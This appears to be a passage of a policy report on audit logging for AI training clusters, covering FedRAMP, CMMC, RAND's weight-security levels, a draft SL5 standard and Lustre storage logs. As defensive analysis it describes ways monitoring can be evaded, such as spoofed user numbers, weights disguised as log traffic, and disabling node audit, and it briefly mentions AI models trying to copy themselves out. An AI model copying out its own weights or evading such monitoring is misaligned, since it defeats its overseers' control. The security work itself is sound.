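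FedRAMP's current AU family does not refer to M-21-31 in any value or guidance. FedRAMP also removed nearly all guidance of this kind from the other families, so the references in AC-4(4) and SI-4(10) are probably gone. The June notice came 25 days after Vought rescinded the mandate, but it mentions neither M-21-31 nor M-26-14. FedRAMP does not seem to have issued separate advice on the change.

Providers with an existing Rev5 certification can keep the old values until their first independent assessment after 1 January 2027. Under the notice, this is the first assessment completed after that date, while under the final rules it is the first one started after it. An assessment that runs from December 2026 to February 2027 would therefore trigger the switch under the notice but not under the final rules, which are newer and presumably prevail. FedRAMP (2026) has kept the old baselines online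 since 24 June for reference only.

M-26-14 requires agencies to keep logs for at least 12 months, but FedRAMP no longer specifies how long a cloud provider must keep them. An agency can export the logs and store them itself, or require the provider by contract to keep them longer. Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) predicts that M-26-14 will affect providers through contracts, service-level agreements and agencies' security reviews.

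Vought requires agencies to give logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a known or suspected compromise, within the requested time where practicable. On a rented cluster, the provider may hold the only records of what its own administrators did, so an agency without a contractual right to those records might be unable to hand them over.

### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP 20x is meant to replace Rev5 altogether. A provider shows that it achieves a set of outcomes, called key security indicators, and supports this with automated checks. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026) contains the five indicators most relevant to this report. The last column gives examples of checks that a GPU cloud could run, but FedRAMP does not prescribe them.

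| Indicator | Outcome | A possible check on a GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Logging Event Types | The provider keeps and reviews a list of what it logs | Compare the list with the scheduler's list of machines |
| Operating SIEM Capability | Logging is central and resists tampering | Open a decoy checkpoint and see whether the record reaches the SIEM |
| Reviewing Logs | The provider persistently reviews and audits logs | Measure how long analysts take to respond to the decoy |
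| Authorizing Log Access | People can see only the logs they need, while they need them | Flag any account with permanent access |
| Evaluating Configurations | The provider persistently tests machine settings | Compare each node's logging settings with the approved ones |

FedRAMP makes the indicator on log access optional in some cases. None of the five indicators sets a retention period, a list of events or a review frequency. The SIEM indicator refers to AU-11, but FedRAMP now sets no value for that control either.

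The larger difference from Rev5 is in the evidence. The old templates had a box for each control with the question "What is the solution and how is it implemented?" The provider wrote a description, and the assessor checked it. A provider might truthfully write that every storage server forwards its logs, then a month later add ten servers that do not, and the gap could go unnoticed until the next assessment.

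Under 20x, a Class C provider needs at least two automated methods to verify each indicator, and a Class D provider needs at least four. They must also supply past results, covering six months for Class C and 18 months for Class D. For Class B, FedRAMP recommends but does not require one automated method and some history. The results record whether the checks passed, so a provider can have 18 months of results without having kept 18 months of logs.

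Automated checks should catch the ten forgotten servers within hours, which is an improvement, but the provider decides what to check. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* advises providers to start from what they already do and measure, so a provider that has never logged checkpoint reads is unlikely to start with them. Four automated methods could then confirm every hour that the provider's chosen events are being logged, without detecting that checkpoint reads are missing. A check on the percentage of machines sending logs would have the same weakness as M-26-14's coverage score.

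The contrast will also narrow because FedRAMP is replacing long written security plans with machine-readable records of a provider's security decisions, and this change will apply to Rev5 services as well.

#### Where 20x stands in late 2026

MeriTalk reported that FedRAMP would open applications for Class A on 3 August and for Classes B and C on 31 August. The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028 unless FedRAMP is directed otherwise.

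Class D is further behind. According to FedScoop, FedRAMP planned a Class D pilot for the first half of fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027). The provider of a cluster whose weights would cause severe harm if stolen can either pursue a Rev5 certification that FedRAMP is already phasing out or wait for a 20x class that has at best reached the pilot stage.

A Class A certificate gives an agency little assurance about logging. FedRAMP requires none of the five indicators in the table above for Class A, though it does require an indicator called Logging Changes from the change management group.

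### What the certificate covers

A certificate covers only the machines, software and services that the assessor examined, which together are called the authorisation boundary. FedRAMP's newer term for this is the minimum assessment scope, which includes whatever is likely to handle federal customers' information or affect its security.

A provider with a certified cloud can still sell services outside its FedRAMP boundary. Its newest GPU servers, managed training service or fastest storage may have gone on sale before an assessor reviewed them. If an agency trains a model on certified compute nodes but saves checkpoints to an uncertified file system, it has no FedRAMP assurance for the storage where the weights are easiest to copy.

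Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, publishes a list of the services that each certification covers. The entries that matter most for training are EC2, which rents out servers, including ones with GPUs; SageMaker AI, a managed service for training models; and FSx, which offers several kinds of file storage, including the parallel file system Lustre. AWS has listed all three as covered at both moderate and high, but the SageMaker AI entry has excluded Studio Lab, a free tool for experiments, and the outside workers whom customers can hire through the service to label data.

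An agency with a high-impact cluster has to check the service, the region and the type of server. AWS's FedRAMP High authorisation has covered GovCloud, its separate regions for government customers and regulated industries, while its ordinary US regions have had a Moderate authorisation. A GPU model available in an ordinary region may not be available in GovCloud.

The customer also has to turn on much of the logging. AWS's instructions for M-21-31 told customers how to enable access logs for S3 storage and flow logs for their networks. If an agency doesn't enable the S3 logs, someone could copy a checkpoint from a fully certified service without leaving a record that the agency can search. Cloud.gov, a government-run platform for agencies' own applications, divided the work similarly. According to its guide, *OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance*, agencies would meet the lowest passing tier by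 default but had to set up and forward application logs to reach the higher tiers.

The boundary matters most for companies that train their own models. A developer might train a model on a private cluster, using no federal data, and then sell agencies access to it through a certified cloud service. The servers that run the model for agencies are inside the boundary, along with their copy of the weights. The training cluster holds months of checkpoints and the same weights, which would be just as useful to a thief, but it can remain outside because it never handles federal information. An assessor might object that tampering with the model during training could endanger federal data later. The developer would probably reply that the model arrives as a finished component, like purchased software.

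### Defence contracts

Private clusters that are not government clouds probably come under binding federal rules most often through defence contracts. The rules apply if the cluster handles controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law or policy requires people to protect, such as technical data on a weapon.

DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard clause in defence contracts, currently requires contractors to protect such information under NIST SP 800-171. SP 800-171 is a shorter set of requirements for systems outside government, drawn largely from the moderate baseline. The Defense Department checks that contractors comply through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme.

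CMMC began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly with self-assessments. The rule set 10 November 2026 as the start of a second phase, in which many contracts require certification by an outside assessor. CMMC has three levels:

- **Level 1** covers basic protection of contract information and has no requirements on audit logs.
- **Level 2** has the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, Revision 2, nine of which concern audit and accountability.
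- **Level 3** adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive programmes, including a SOC that operates around the clock.

At Level 2, a contractor must keep enough records to investigate unauthorised activity, review which events it logs, synchronise its clocks, raise an alert when logging fails and protect the logs from tampering. It must also be able to trace actions to individual users, which AU-3 alone does not guarantee. But SP 800-171 gives no list of events and no retention period, so a contractor has much the same freedom as an operator setting the values that NIST leaves open. If someone copied a checkpoint at night, the round-the-clock SOC required at Level 3 would help more than the Level 2 logging rules, provided an alert reached an analyst in time.

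The contract clause requires a contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and to preserve images of the affected systems and relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after the report. This protects the evidence that exists when someone discovers the theft, but not logs that the contractor deleted earlier.

If the contractor puts CUI in an outside cloud, the clause requires the provider to meet the FedRAMP moderate baseline or an equivalent standard. That requirement used to include weekly log reviews and 90 days of online log storage. As FedRAMP removes its prescribed values, the clause will still require the controls but will set few specific frequencies or retention periods.

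A company can keep most of its machines out of CMMC by confining CUI to a separate system. A cluster that trains a general-purpose model on commercial data would normally stay out of scope, even if the company has large defence contracts. The CMMC rule does not specifically address model weights, so its application is less clear when a contractor fine-tunes a model on CUI. Models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, which is a good reason to protect the resulting weights as CUI.

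### AI security in the defence authorisation act

Congress has started to close that gap with two sections on AI security in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to write a policy for securing its own AI systems. Section 1513 requires the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires from contractors. The framework must cover model weights, along with threats such as theft, tampering and insiders.

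Section 1513 is in force, but it instructs the department and does not bind contractors directly. Contractors will have to comply once the department puts the framework into its procurement rules. Congress suggested building the framework on existing programmes such as CMMC. The act mentions continuous monitoring but does not specify which events to log or how long to keep the records. The framework's usefulness will depend on those details. If the department only reuses the nine audit requirements in SP 800-171, a contractor could comply without logging who reads its checkpoints.

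This would still be the first federal procurement standard aimed specifically at protecting model weights, and it could apply to clusters that hold no CUI. Its scope depends on whether the department covers only the systems that serve the department or also the clusters where a supplier trained the model.

### Export rules

For a few months in 2025, export rules looked likely to impose stricter security on private clusters than any contract did. In January, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies that wanted broad permission to build data centres abroad had to accept security conditions that drew on FedRAMP High standards.

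Under those standards, private operators would have had to meet the high baseline's logging requirements even if they never worked for the government.

None of this happened, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It objected to the rule's burden on American companies and its effect on relations with other countries, but not specifically to the security conditions.

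The announcement left in place a narrower programme from October 2024, under which approved data centres abroad can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants must describe their physical and computer security, but the programme has no fixed list of events to log. Export law requires companies to keep records of sales and shipments for five years, but these would not show who opened a file. The Commerce Department can also attach security conditions to an individual licence. It does not normally publish licences, so some operators may have logging duties that outsiders cannot see.

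## Monitoring expected at the higher security levels for model weights

Current rules let most private developers decide what to log on a training cluster. The most detailed advice written for them is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which set out security levels after interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The levels depend on who is trying to steal the weights, so they cover insiders and state hackers. NIST's federal baselines leave out these attackers because they depend on how much harm a theft would cause.

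### Five kinds of attacker

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks on thousands of systems at once |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
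| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups that can run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

The experts largely agreed on the measures needed for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The advice for the highest levels is therefore a compromise between these views.

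### Logging and monitoring at each level

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it, so the table lists only what is new.

| Level | Logging | Monitoring of access to weights | Insider threats | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Which account accessed the weights or their storage, and when | None beyond the log | None | Basic; possibly one person, who can audit the logs |
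| SL2 | All sensitive interactions, in a store that accepts new records but no edits | Regular searches for stray copies, or a mechanism that prevents them | Not part of the threat model | Protocols and funding; qualified staff on call at all hours; reports of severe breaches to law enforcement |
| SL3 | Every authorised copy of the full weights | Manual review of samples; automated anomaly detection; frequent checks for compromise | Background checks; screening every six months for people with access; channels for reporting suspicions | Decoy copies of the weights; a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger |
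| SL4 | Hardware protection for the logs; a record of everyone who enters | An alert for any communication outside known patterns | Programmes modelled on those for classified data and nuclear weapons; occasional integrity tests | A team of about 100, at least ten of them with experience of state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Nothing new | Nothing new | Supervision of everyone who enters | Nothing new |

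A sensitive interaction is direct access to the weights, to code that can access them, or to any code or configuration that affects the system's security. A private operator can pass an assessment against NIST's high baseline without logging successful reads of checkpoints if the assessor accepts its explanation. That operator would not meet SL2 and might not meet SL1.

The benchmark tables do not specify what a record must contain, how accurate the clocks must be or how long to keep the logs. A developer could match every entry in the logging column and still delete its records after a week, so it also needs something like the AU family.

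#### The same theft at different levels

If an administrator copies a 1.4-terabyte checkpoint to an outside computer at night, a developer at SL1 should have a record of the account and the time, but the administrator might be able to delete it. At SL2 the record should survive because nobody can edit the log store. But RAND does not yet require anyone at SL2 to look for unusual access to the weights, so the record might go unread for months. RAND says insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

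At SL3, an administrator's attempt to copy the weights should fail. Even authorised users may reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and several people must approve each full copy. If the administrator got around these controls, monitoring software should detect the jump in traffic and the long connection. It should also add up each user's activity across sessions to detect anyone copying the weights a little at a time.

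Many research teams would find this hard to accept. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows do not comply, including popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally), because they give users full access to the weights. A parallel file system gives the same access if every researcher on a project can open the checkpoints.

At SL4, hardware must also protect the logs. They pass through a data diode, which lets data move in only one direction, to a separate network with no other connections, so an administrator on the cluster cannot reach the stored records. Anomaly detection is also stricter. Any communication raises an alert unless it matches one of a small number of behaviours that the security team already understands. This would be unworkable on a cluster where researchers run new code every day, so it depends on SL4's other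 restrictions, which leave very few ways to communicate with the machines that hold the weights.

The most important of these restrictions is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. RAND gives 5% of the size of the weights per year as an example. For the 1.4-terabyte checkpoint, this is 70 gigabytes a year, so the administrator's copy would take 20 years instead of 19 minutes.

At SL5 the benchmark relies on isolation, guards and supervision to make theft physically difficult, and adds no monitoring measures. A developer may keep the weights on a completely isolated network, with no more than 50 gigabytes leaving each month by any route, including drives and paper.

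A limit of 50 gigabytes a month is generous for a model of this size, because a thief does not need the full 1.4 terabytes. Models still work fairly well with each weight stored in 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits, the 4-bit copy takes up 350 gigabytes, which would fit within seven months' allowance. The limit makes more sense for much larger models. For this one, the protection would come mainly from the rule that several people must review and approve everything that leaves.

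#### Watching employees

The insider-threat programme at SL3 relies on colleagues as well as software. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND also recommends telling employees that the company monitors access to the weights, as a deterrent.

SL4 adds some monitoring that most employees cannot see. It also puts everyone with access to internal systems under a programme like the one the government requires for classified data. People with direct access to the weights come under a stricter programme, modelled on the military's Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons.

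Decoys are more controversial. A fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee should use can trigger an alert as soon as someone opens it. Many of the experts thought decoys were ineffective, but one would take little work to add to a cluster that already logs file access.

#### Federal standards within the levels

RAND's benchmarks include some federal standards. SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171, and those in CMMC Level 3 once the Defense Department finished them. SL4 includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, though the developer does not need a certificate.

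SL4 is less specific about logging, and therefore weaker, than it was in 2024 because FedRAMP has since dropped most of its set values. Nobody has revised SL4 itself.

### Protecting research ideas

An attacker who cannot steal a model's weights may try to steal the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods, which include training techniques and design know-how. According to the paper, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stealing these methods could therefore save a competitor years of work.

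The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, address the same five kinds of attacker as the levels for weights. An organisation first protects its weights at a suitable level and then adds the measures for insights. The two levels can differ, so a developer might choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good ordinary security. ISL3 adds formal data classification, insider-threat programmes and network segmentation. At ISL4 and ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect measures such as isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The main principle is compartmentalisation, meaning that few people know the whole of an important method.

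An important idea may fit in a few lines of code, so a limit on outbound data would not stop it from leaking, and an alert for large transfers would not detect it. A SOC would instead need records from code repositories, document stores and messaging systems, most of which are outside the training cluster. Even these records would not capture a conversation at a conference. Experts rated such human leaks as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, even amateurs.

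### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The most developed plan for reaching it comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the task force itself, lists AI developers, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials among the participants and states that current best practice still falls short of SL5.

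Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to a billion dollars.

The proposed network has no connection to the outside world. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the machines that train or run the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Researchers do most of their other work on the wider SL5 network.

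Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as a partial overlay on SP 800-53. This version covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It draws on ten families of controls but omits the AU family. This order is reasonable because a developer can change its logging settings much faster than it can build a shielded data centre. But a log network separate from the weights also needs space, cabling and hardware, and a developer that leaves these until later may have to rebuild.

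#### The monitoring it already requires

Thiergart and colleagues give no separate entry to SI-4, the main NIST control on system monitoring. They mention it and the incident-handling control IR-4 only as additional safeguards against data leaving an enclave. They also list measuring bandwidth use, profiling normal traffic and looking for data hidden inside other data under the same heading.

The overlay's entries from the SI family (system and information integrity) mostly concern the integrity of what runs in an enclave. The entry for SI-7(15), which deals with signed code, comes closest to an audit requirement. It requires organisations to continuously verify attestations (cryptographic proofs of what each AI chip is running) and keep tamper-evident logs of the process. These measures would help reveal that someone had loaded unauthorised code onto a GPU, but would not show who asked an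 approved program to read a checkpoint.

Other SI entries concern incoming data, such as training data that an attacker has poisoned. The developer must keep samples of malicious content for analysis and record which version of its detector screened each dataset, so that it can rescreen the data when the detector improves.

The personnel sections assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the lowest level to intensive monitoring of activity on restricted systems at the highest. Anyone below the highest level needs an escort in the secure zones, and the escort's employer must log all the visitor's activities. Two people, including at least one top-level custodian, must approve operations on the weights.

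The draft standard is less strict than RAND's SL3 in one respect. It requires full rescreening of the most trusted staff every 13 months, while RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights. Continuous monitoring may compensate for this, but a separate document covers the techniques and the thresholds for action. Privacy law in California and Illinois may, however, restrict how closely a company can monitor its employees. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, and it matters because many AI developers are based in California.

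#### What existing baselines would add

The missing audit controls are supposed to come from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle information classified as secret. Thiergart and colleagues say that the complete overlay will build on IL6, which incorporates FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253. CNSSI 1253 is the instruction agencies use to choose controls for national security systems, which M-26-14 does not cover. A later version of the overlay will map all three to SL5.

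FedRAMP High would include the high baseline's AU controls, such as separate storage for logs, along with SI-4 and the incident response controls. It would no longer specify which events a developer must log or how long to keep the records.

CNSSI 1253 could fill some of those blanks, because it selects controls and also assigns values to many of them. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned prototype of a tool for browsing the controls, CNSSI 1253 takes precedence over FedRAMP High wherever the two disagree within IL6. The prototype misstates the full name of IL6, so it is weak evidence for the order of precedence. Thiergart and colleagues mention that CNSSI 1253 also requires validated cryptography and checks on the startup process for all components that support them.

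Even a complete mapping to IL6 would fall short of SL5. RAND says that SL5 needs protection equivalent to that for top secret and sensitive compartmented information, while IL6 covers information only up to secret. The draft already exceeds IL6 on buildings by using the standards for compartmented facilities. The group has not yet decided whether audit and monitoring should also exceed IL6.

### Getting logs out of a weight enclave

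A security operations center (SOC) needs logs from the machines it protects, but a weight enclave restricts how much data can leave those machines. Thiergart and colleagues say the limit should depend on the size of the model and the threat, and they leave specific thresholds as an open question.

RAND's example figures show the scale of the problem. Suppose the 8,000-GPU cluster is an enclave that holds the 1.4-terabyte checkpoint and writes 5 terabytes of logs a day. The middle row follows RAND's advice to allow for compressed or partial copies by treating the weights as at most a tenth of their actual size. The last column is based on 500-byte log records.

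| Limit on data leaving | Allowance per day | Daily logs compared with allowance | Records that would fit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of 1.4 terabytes per year | 192 megabytes | 26,000 times larger | 384,000 |
| 5% per year, treating the weights as ten times smaller | 19 megabytes | 260,000 times larger | 38,000 |
| 50 gigabytes per month | 1.6 gigabytes | 3,000 times larger | 3.3 million |

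Compression would not close a gap this large. Even if the cluster wrote a hundredth as many logs, they would be 260 times too big for the first limit. One record per minute from each of the 1,000 compute nodes would total 720 megabytes a day, nearly four times that limit. The logs would also have to share the limit with everything else that leaves the enclave, including the model's answers.

Giving the logs their own fast link, exempt from the limit, would be a serious mistake if the link led to an ordinary SOC. An intruder who controlled a compute node could disguise pieces of the weights as log entries, and a link fast enough for 5 terabytes a day could carry the whole checkpoint in under seven hours. A data diode would not help, because it blocks incoming traffic and the weights would be going out. The intruder might be the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try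 to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat, though this version has no measures specifically against them.

#### Where to put the security operations centre

A SOC that runs in a commercial cloud is impossible here, because the whole SL5 network has no outside connections. Putting the SOC on the wider SL5 network does not solve the problem either, since logs from an enclave must still cross the enclave's boundary. The developer has several options:

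| Option | What analysts can see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run the detection software inside the enclave and send out alerts | Alerts and a few supporting records | More software next to the weights |
| Send selected records out within the limit | Up to a few hundred thousand records a day under the 5% limit | Nobody can examine the records left behind |
| Send all logs one way to a sealed log network in the same building | Everything, if they work inside that network | The log network needs the same protection as the enclave |
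| Carry logs out on encrypted drives | Everything, hours or days late | A drive could also carry the weights |

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to save bandwidth that would also apply to log export, which they do not discuss. A developer can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or process the data there and send out only the results. Detection software in the enclave would need testing and signing like any other code there. Analysts could not easily write new search programs during an investigation, because the draft bans interactive coding in the enclave.

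The sealed log network comes from RAND's SL4, which combines one-way links for logs with the 5% limit on data leaving for the external world. RAND does not specify whether an isolated log network counts as external. If it does, the developer cannot send the full log stream without exceeding the limit. Otherwise, the developer has to assume that an intruder could push weights into the log network, and guard it accordingly.

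The best design would probably send all logs to a sealed network next to the enclave, where software and a small team of analysts could search them, and forward alerts and the most useful records to the main SOC within the limit. Even the strictest limit in the first table allows 38,000 records a day, which should be enough to cover logins, administrators' commands and every time anything other than the training job opens a checkpoint. This design also fits M-26-14, which lets agencies leave logs where they are as long as analysts can query them.

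A developer with enclaves in several cities would still have trouble tracking an intruder between them. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so analysts would have to compare alerts centrally and then request the full logs on encrypted drives. The draft allows drives for transfers above the limit, but RAND's SL5 counts data moved on drives towards its limit of 50 gigabytes a month. One day of the example cluster's logs is 100 times that amount.

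The conflict is less damaging than it appears from the numbers, because a strict limit gives the SOC more time to detect a theft. At 192 megabytes a day, a theft over the network that is found a week late has taken about 1.3 gigabytes, or 0.1% of the checkpoint. Fast alerts still matter for other threats, such as sabotage of a training run, theft of a short piece of code, or someone walking out with a drive.

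All of this assumes that limiting output is practical, and experts disagreed sharply on whether it is. Some told RAND that it was extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, and that a developer would otherwise need different controls.

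### What is known about developers

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework that ties safety measures, including security, to how dangerous a model is. RAND found in 2024 that such frameworks had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its security levels as a rough blueprint for those plans.

A developer's promise to reach a level is easier to check if the developer also says which measures it has taken. For logging, it could say whether it records every access to the weights, whether administrators can edit those records, and whether anyone reviews them. These answers would distinguish SL1 from SL2 and SL3 without revealing much to an attacker.

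Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank them but add that this does not imply endorsement of everything in the document. Their help shows that the companies take SL5 seriously enough to spend time on it, but it does not commit either company to any form of logging.

Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a conference talk given that May, that the levels developers had reached were not publicly stated anywhere. She estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She leads the task force and talks to these companies, so she is better placed than most outsiders to judge. But she gave no breakdown by company or type of measure, and the estimate is now a year and a half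 old.

Another remark in the same talk suggests that some developers had not fully implemented even SL2. Thiergart said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers, partly because a company cannot monitor copies it has lost track of. Even excellent cluster logs might not reveal a theft from a laptop.

### Whether any rule adopts the levels

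The levels are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. None of the federal rules described so far, including M-26-14, FedRAMP and CMMC, requires a developer to reach SL3 or any other level. The levels are most likely to be adopted through the security framework that Congress told the Defense Department to develop under section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, because that framework must cover theft of model weights. The department could draw on RAND's benchmarks but does not have to.

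Thiergart suggested that policymakers offer incentives, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, to developers that reach a given level. Private contracts could also adopt the levels. For example, a developer could require the company that hosts its GPUs to meet SL3.

Any such rule or contract would have to specify more than a security level. RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. A contract that required SL3 without giving details could lead to a dispute over how often staff must review access to the weights, or whether a week of logs is enough.

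A logging requirement would also have to specify who checks compliance. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager may approve its secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this kind of self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An outside assessor could test logging fairly easily by opening a decoy model checkpoint without warning and seeing whether anyone calls about it.

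## Testing the requirements on GPU nodes and parallel storage

An assessor can test any cluster by opening a decoy checkpoint, but the operator can respond only if the cluster records the event, links it to a person and delivers the record to someone who will review it. The federal rules mostly assume that machines can do this, because ordinary servers can. On a GPU cluster, some of the expected records do not exist or are unreliable, so the operator has to offer a compensating control, a different measure that gives comparable protection.

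NIST allows for this in its overlay for high-performance computing, which adapts the moderate baseline to supercomputers. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) tailors 60 controls. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), gives encryption as an example. Encrypting all traffic between nodes may be impractical, so an operator can keep it on a private network with no route to the outside.

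### Linking a record to a person

AU-3 requires an identity in every record, and M-26-14 requires agencies to be able to determine who was behind an operation. Both depend on being able to trace an account name to a person. This is usually possible on a login node, but a training job may run for weeks under an account shared by a team, or under a service account, which belongs to a program. Every file the job opens then appears in the log under that account, regardless of who started the job.

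Linux identifies users by number, and a storage server typically accepts the number a node sends without verifying it. An intruder with administrator rights on a node could therefore send another user's number. The resulting record would contain every element that AU-3 requires but identify the wrong person.

Lustre, a parallel file system, shows what a storage server can record. According to *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2026), it runs on most of the hundred largest supercomputers, and its users include the AI company xAI. Lustre's metadata servers, which keep track of file names, owners and locations, can write each operation to an internal log called a changelog. In *Lustre Audit with Changelogs* (2017), Buisson, an engineer at a storage company, found that these logs lacked some information an auditor needs, and presented patches to add the user and group numbers, the network address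 of the requesting node, and denied attempts to open a file.

The node's address is useful because the scheduler records who was using that node. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) reports that MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre gives each compute node to only one user at a time. Users can log in to a node only while they have a job running there. At such a site, a node and a time are enough to identify an account, even if the user number in the storage log is false. The operator can also compare the storage log with the scheduler's log automatically. If the storage server records user 5012 on node 417 while the scheduler has assigned that node to user 3007, the SOC should get an alert.

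This comparison would miss an intruder who takes over a node and keeps using its legitimate user's account. It also doesn't identify anyone if the scheduler records only a shared account. The operator could fix that by having people submit jobs under their own names, even if the jobs then run under the team's account. In the draft overlay, Guo and colleagues recommend repeating multi-factor authentication whenever someone changes identity inside the system. A switch to a shared account would then leave a record tied to one person.

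Dilger also lists a newer Lustre option that identifies machines by a cryptographic key or Kerberos, a login system, instead of by network address. This would stop a rogue machine from posing as node 417 by using its address, but not an intruder who already controls node 417 and can use its key.

An assessor could reasonably accept storage records that show only a node and a number if the operator can match them to the scheduler's records. To test this, the assessor could have someone open a decoy checkpoint from a job that runs under a shared account, then ask the operator to identify that person by name.

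### Recording access to checkpoints and training data

NIST warns that logging every file access may slow a system too much. On a training cluster, this depends almost entirely on which files the operator logs. The figures below rest on three assumptions, which are illustrative and not measurements from a real site:

- Each GPU writes one checkpoint file an hour.
- Each GPU opens a training data file 100 times a second.
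- Each record takes up 500 bytes.

| | Checkpoint files | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Events across 8,000 GPUs | 192,000 writes a day | 800,000 opens a second, or 69 billion a day |
| Size of the records per day | 96 megabytes | 35 terabytes |
| Size of the records for 12 months | 35 gigabytes | 12.6 petabytes |

A year of checkpoint records would fit on a phone, but the training data records would be a serious burden even for a national laboratory. *Monitoring HPC Security at LLNL* (Lee, 2024) describes a log store at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with about 2 petabytes of hard disks and 112 terabytes of flash storage. At 35 terabytes a day, the example cluster would fill it in two months.

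The result for checkpoints does not depend much on the assumptions. Even if each GPU wrote a file every ten minutes, the records would total less than 600 megabytes a day. The result for training data is much less certain. If the team packed many training examples into each file, so that each GPU opened only one file a minute, the records would shrink to about 6 gigabytes a day and the operator could keep them all.

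The table counts checkpoint writes but not reads, and a thief would read the files. Reads should also be rare, because a job needs its checkpoints mainly when it restarts. If the job restarted five times a day and each GPU read one file per restart, these reads would add 40,000 records, or 20 megabytes, a day.

The operator can therefore practically log every opening of a checkpoint, including by the training job itself. Exempting the job would reduce logging too little to justify the risk of missing misuse of its account. For training data, the operator could log failed access attempts and any access by a program other than the usual data loader, plus one entry per job listing the datasets it used.

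#### What a storage record contains

Buisson's tests give a rough check on these sizes. Creating 10,000 files on Lustre produced 30,000 changelog entries, reading them produced another 20,000, and removing them produced 10,000 more. Each entry was about 125 bytes. At these rates, writing the checkpoints would produce 72 megabytes of entries a day and reading the training data would produce about 17 terabytes, so the contrast between them is just as large.

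A changelog shows that someone opened a file but not how much of it they read. Degremont (2021), in *Lustre log question(s)*, explains that changelogs mostly record metadata changes and do not record changes to a file's content. However, M-26-14 requires agencies to be able to determine how much data an incident affected. An operator could assume that whoever opened a checkpoint took the whole file, then compare the file's size with the amount of traffic that left through the access zone. This may overstate the loss, but for model weights, overstating it is safer than understating it.

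Selecting files by location is also difficult. Buisson's patches let administrators turn on auditing for particular groups of machines, and Lustre also lets them choose which types of event to record, but neither setting can select a directory. The simplest solution is probably to put checkpoints on their own file system and log everything there. Linux's own audit system can watch a single directory, but it runs on the compute nodes, where an intruder with administrator rights could turn it off.

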